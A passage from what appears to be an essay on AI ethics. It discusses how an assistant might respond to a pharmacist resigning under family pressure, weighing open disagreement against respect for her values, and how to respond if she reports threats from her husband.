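If the assistant disagrees openly, the pharmacist knows that the opinion is the assistant's. But she didn't ask for an opinion about marriage, and she may take it as contempt for her family. It may also be based on a mistake about her household. An assistant that gives the same opinion to a great many women could push them towards one view of marriage, even though it is honest with each of them. If the pharmacist's husband reads her messages, either an objection or a question could get her into trouble.

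Some useful replies don't require assuming anything about her priorities. The assistant could mention that her employer may offer unpaid leave, or suggest she check how a long break would affect her professional registration. If she has said that the household is in debt, the assistant could also point out that losing her salary might cause more tension than her job does. This last point is an internal critique based on her commitment to the family, much like the objections that Confucian texts expect from a filial child.

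For an ordinary resignation, the assistant could write the letter, mention unpaid leave and ask one open question. If the pharmacist says she wants to go, it should not press her further. If she says her husband has threatened her, the assistant doesn't need to know how she ranks her marriage and her career. It should say openly that the threats are wrong, ask whether it is safe for her to write, and tell her where she can get help.
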